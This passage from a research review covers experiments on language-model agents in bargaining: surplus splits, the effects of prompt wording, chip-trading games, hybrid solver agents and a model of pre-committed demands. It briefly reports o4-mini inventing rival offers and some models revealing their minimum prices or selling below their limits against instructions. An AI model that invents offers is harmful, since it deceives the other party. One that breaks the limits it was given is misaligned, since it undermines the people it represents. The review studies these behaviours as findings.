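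When a worthwhile deal existed, the models reached one 86–98% of the time, depending on the model and its role, and broke their own limits in under 1% of cases. The theorem that some worthwhile sales must fail does not rule out such high agreement rates, because it concerns players who hold out for their own gain as much as equilibrium allows. When no worthwhile deal existed, the models sometimes broke their limits under pressure from a skilled opponent. GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of those cases when the buyer was o3, another OpenAI model.

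The division of the surplus depended heavily on the model. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly and won 77% of the surplus on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and kept only 24%. Despite these concessions, it also closed the fewest deals. All the prompts recommended ambitious opening offers and gradual concessions, so the differences come from the models, but the general bargaining style may come from the prompt.

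In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to bargaining strength. A seller would accept as little as $225,000 for a house, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in an earlier experiment typically settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining against a copy of itself, settled at median prices between $225,000 and $228,500.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts so that one side was either strong, with good alternatives and plenty of time, or weak, with few alternatives and little time. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars.

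| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

The prompts gave no figures for the alternatives or the urgency, so theory predicts only the direction in which the price should change. With GPT-4.1-mini, the price moved in the predicted direction when the buyer's position changed. With o4-mini, the price was higher when the seller was weak than when the seller was strong, the opposite of the prediction.

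Wording had a larger effect. The prompts used for the table described the house and gave the prices of similar ones nearby. When the researchers removed these details but kept the same limits, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in every scenario, a drop of at least half the $10,000 range.

Shah and colleagues conclude that models fix on the extremes of the range, whereas people adapt to the situation. Their prompts weaken this conclusion. The instructions for both strong and weak buyers name $225,000 as the "target price", so a model that opens there may simply be following instructions. The researchers also had human results only for the basic version, so the study does not show how people would have handled the other scenarios.

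### What words add to offers

Rubinstein's players don't need to talk, since each already knows everything relevant about the other. When the parties don't know each other's limits, talking could in principle help them find a deal, but it also lets them bluff. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented a rival offer in 7% of its negotiating moves, compared with 3% for people. Other models conceded too much, and several sellers revealed their lowest price early, against instructions.

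Removing messages changed the results surprisingly little. In the house sale, median prices moved by at most $500 when the models could exchange only numbers, and people still settled at $230,000. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus realised fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Five of the nine models divided the surplus much as before. For the others, the effect depended on the company that made the model. Without messages, GPT-5-mini buyers gained about nine percentage points, while the split shifted towards the seller for two Gemini models. Talking seems to help models reach slightly better contracts, but a model's owner can't assume it helps their own side.

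Free text also makes it hard to tell what the parties agreed. "I could see us ending up around £400" might be an offer or a remark. Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by having models submit binding offers through one command and messages through another. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared open conversation with a fixed format for offers, running 30 trials per condition with each of two models. The fixed format always produced agreement, while open conversation did so in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other, a difference of one or two negotiations. The gap looked much larger before they corrected the software that read the conversations.

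### Trade-offs across several goods

There is less evidence on whether models can find the trades between issues that make package deals worthwhile. In Liang and Xu's study, the leading models realised 98.9% of the possible surplus on contracts covering two issues, but the trade-off was easy. The best quantity for the two sides together is the average demand, because a unit costs half its retail price. The buyer already knows the average demand, so neither side has to discover what the other cares about.

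Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. The first gains $0.30 by trading a blue chip for the second's green one, and the second gains $0.40. The players take turns proposing swaps of one colour for another. Each player proposes three times, and they cannot talk.

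The researchers gave the same starting positions to 216 people, to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to a program written for this game. The program keeps a list of the values the other players might have, removes those that their replies contradict, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Each type of player negotiated only with others of the same type. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, were also tested but could not reliably propose valid trades.

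| Players | Share of the possible gains realised |
|---|---|
| Purpose-built program | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The ranges cover games with two, three and four colours, and every kind of player did worse as colours were added. GPT-4o matched people in total gains but traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair even when the values differ. The models often offered several chips for one, sometimes at a loss to themselves, and other models readily accepted. Because they traded away chips early, they often missed better swaps later. They would probably lose a lot by making such offers to the purpose-built program, which asked for more than it gave, though the experiment did not test this pairing.

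The models found some of the available exchanges, but a short program that tracked the other players' preferences found more. Asking the models to draft several proposals and choose the best made little difference. The game allowed only one exchange at a time, so it provides little evidence about offers that cover every issue at once.

### Combining rules with a model

One response is to let a program choose the numbers and a language model write the messages. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes such an agent, which uses Rubinstein's solution with a running estimate of the opponent's discount factor. Its designers had to add safeguards because equilibrium play failed when opponents violated its assumptions. The agent in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) uses theory only as an outer limit and chooses offers from recent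 evidence of how opponents respond. A more refined bargaining model did not improve its results.

Srivastava and Aglan estimated how much a player loses by relying on theory alone. They replayed thousands of games with different versions of their program. GLEE scores each payoff by its percentile among other players' payoffs in the same role and setting. A version that followed only the equilibrium scored about 25 percentile points worse than the full program, and one that insisted on even splits scored about 14 points worse. Much of each gap depends on estimates of what opponents would have accepted. Replays whose outcomes could be determined entirely from recorded decisions account for only 5 to 8 points of the loss in either case. The full program used no language model during play, and its account reached 26th place out of 71.

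*How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that combined fixed policies with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The model could propose a move, a checker rejected illegal moves, and a fixed rule took over if the model failed or ran out of time. The agents played 298,357 GLEE games in August 2026, about a third of which were bargaining games.

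The main experiment compared agents with and without access to information about their opponent's behavior, but only 38 bargaining games qualified. The informed agents scored 2.5 percentile points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 points lower to 19 points higher. In a separate bargaining simulation, the information made results very slightly worse. Both groups of agents combined a language model with fixed rules, so the experiment can't show whether adding the language model helps. It also didn't test whether the agents' deals depended on patience or deadlines.

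### How old the tested models are

In December 2026 the leading public models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. Most of the experiments used much older models.

| Study | Newest models with full results | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3 years |
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2½ years |
| Shah and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini | 1½ years |
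| Bergemann and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1½ years |
| Liang and Xu | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 1 year |

Findings about basic mistakes will probably go out of date first. Among Liang and Xu's models, the older group accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini alone in 36%. The leading models never did so against copies of themselves. All nine models moved unequal splits towards equality, so that tendency may last longer. The results for supply contracts suggest that better models negotiate better. Shah and colleagues write that they do not, but they compared only four small models.

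Training can also change how a model bargains. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they reached fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 recovered the lost deals but lowered their share somewhat. The reward did not distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one, so it did little to teach the models when to refuse.

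### Commitments made before the talks

Future AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't, for example by letting an opponent inspect the program that will bargain for them. In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, published a model of this, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. In the model, two agents first choose and reveal commitments about how they will bargain, then make demands. A commitment can be conditional, such as demanding everything if the other program would provably give in and otherwise accepting no less than half. An agent can also commit in stages, or refuse to learn what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. Rubinstein's theorem requires the players to play an equilibrium. DiGiovanni drops that requirement because agents may be wrong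 about each other's commitments when they make their own. If one locks in a demand for 70%, believing the other will yield, and the other has already locked in 50%, the talks fail even though both would have preferred a deal. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It is also qualitative, so it doesn't predict how often such failures would happen or what split the agents would reach.
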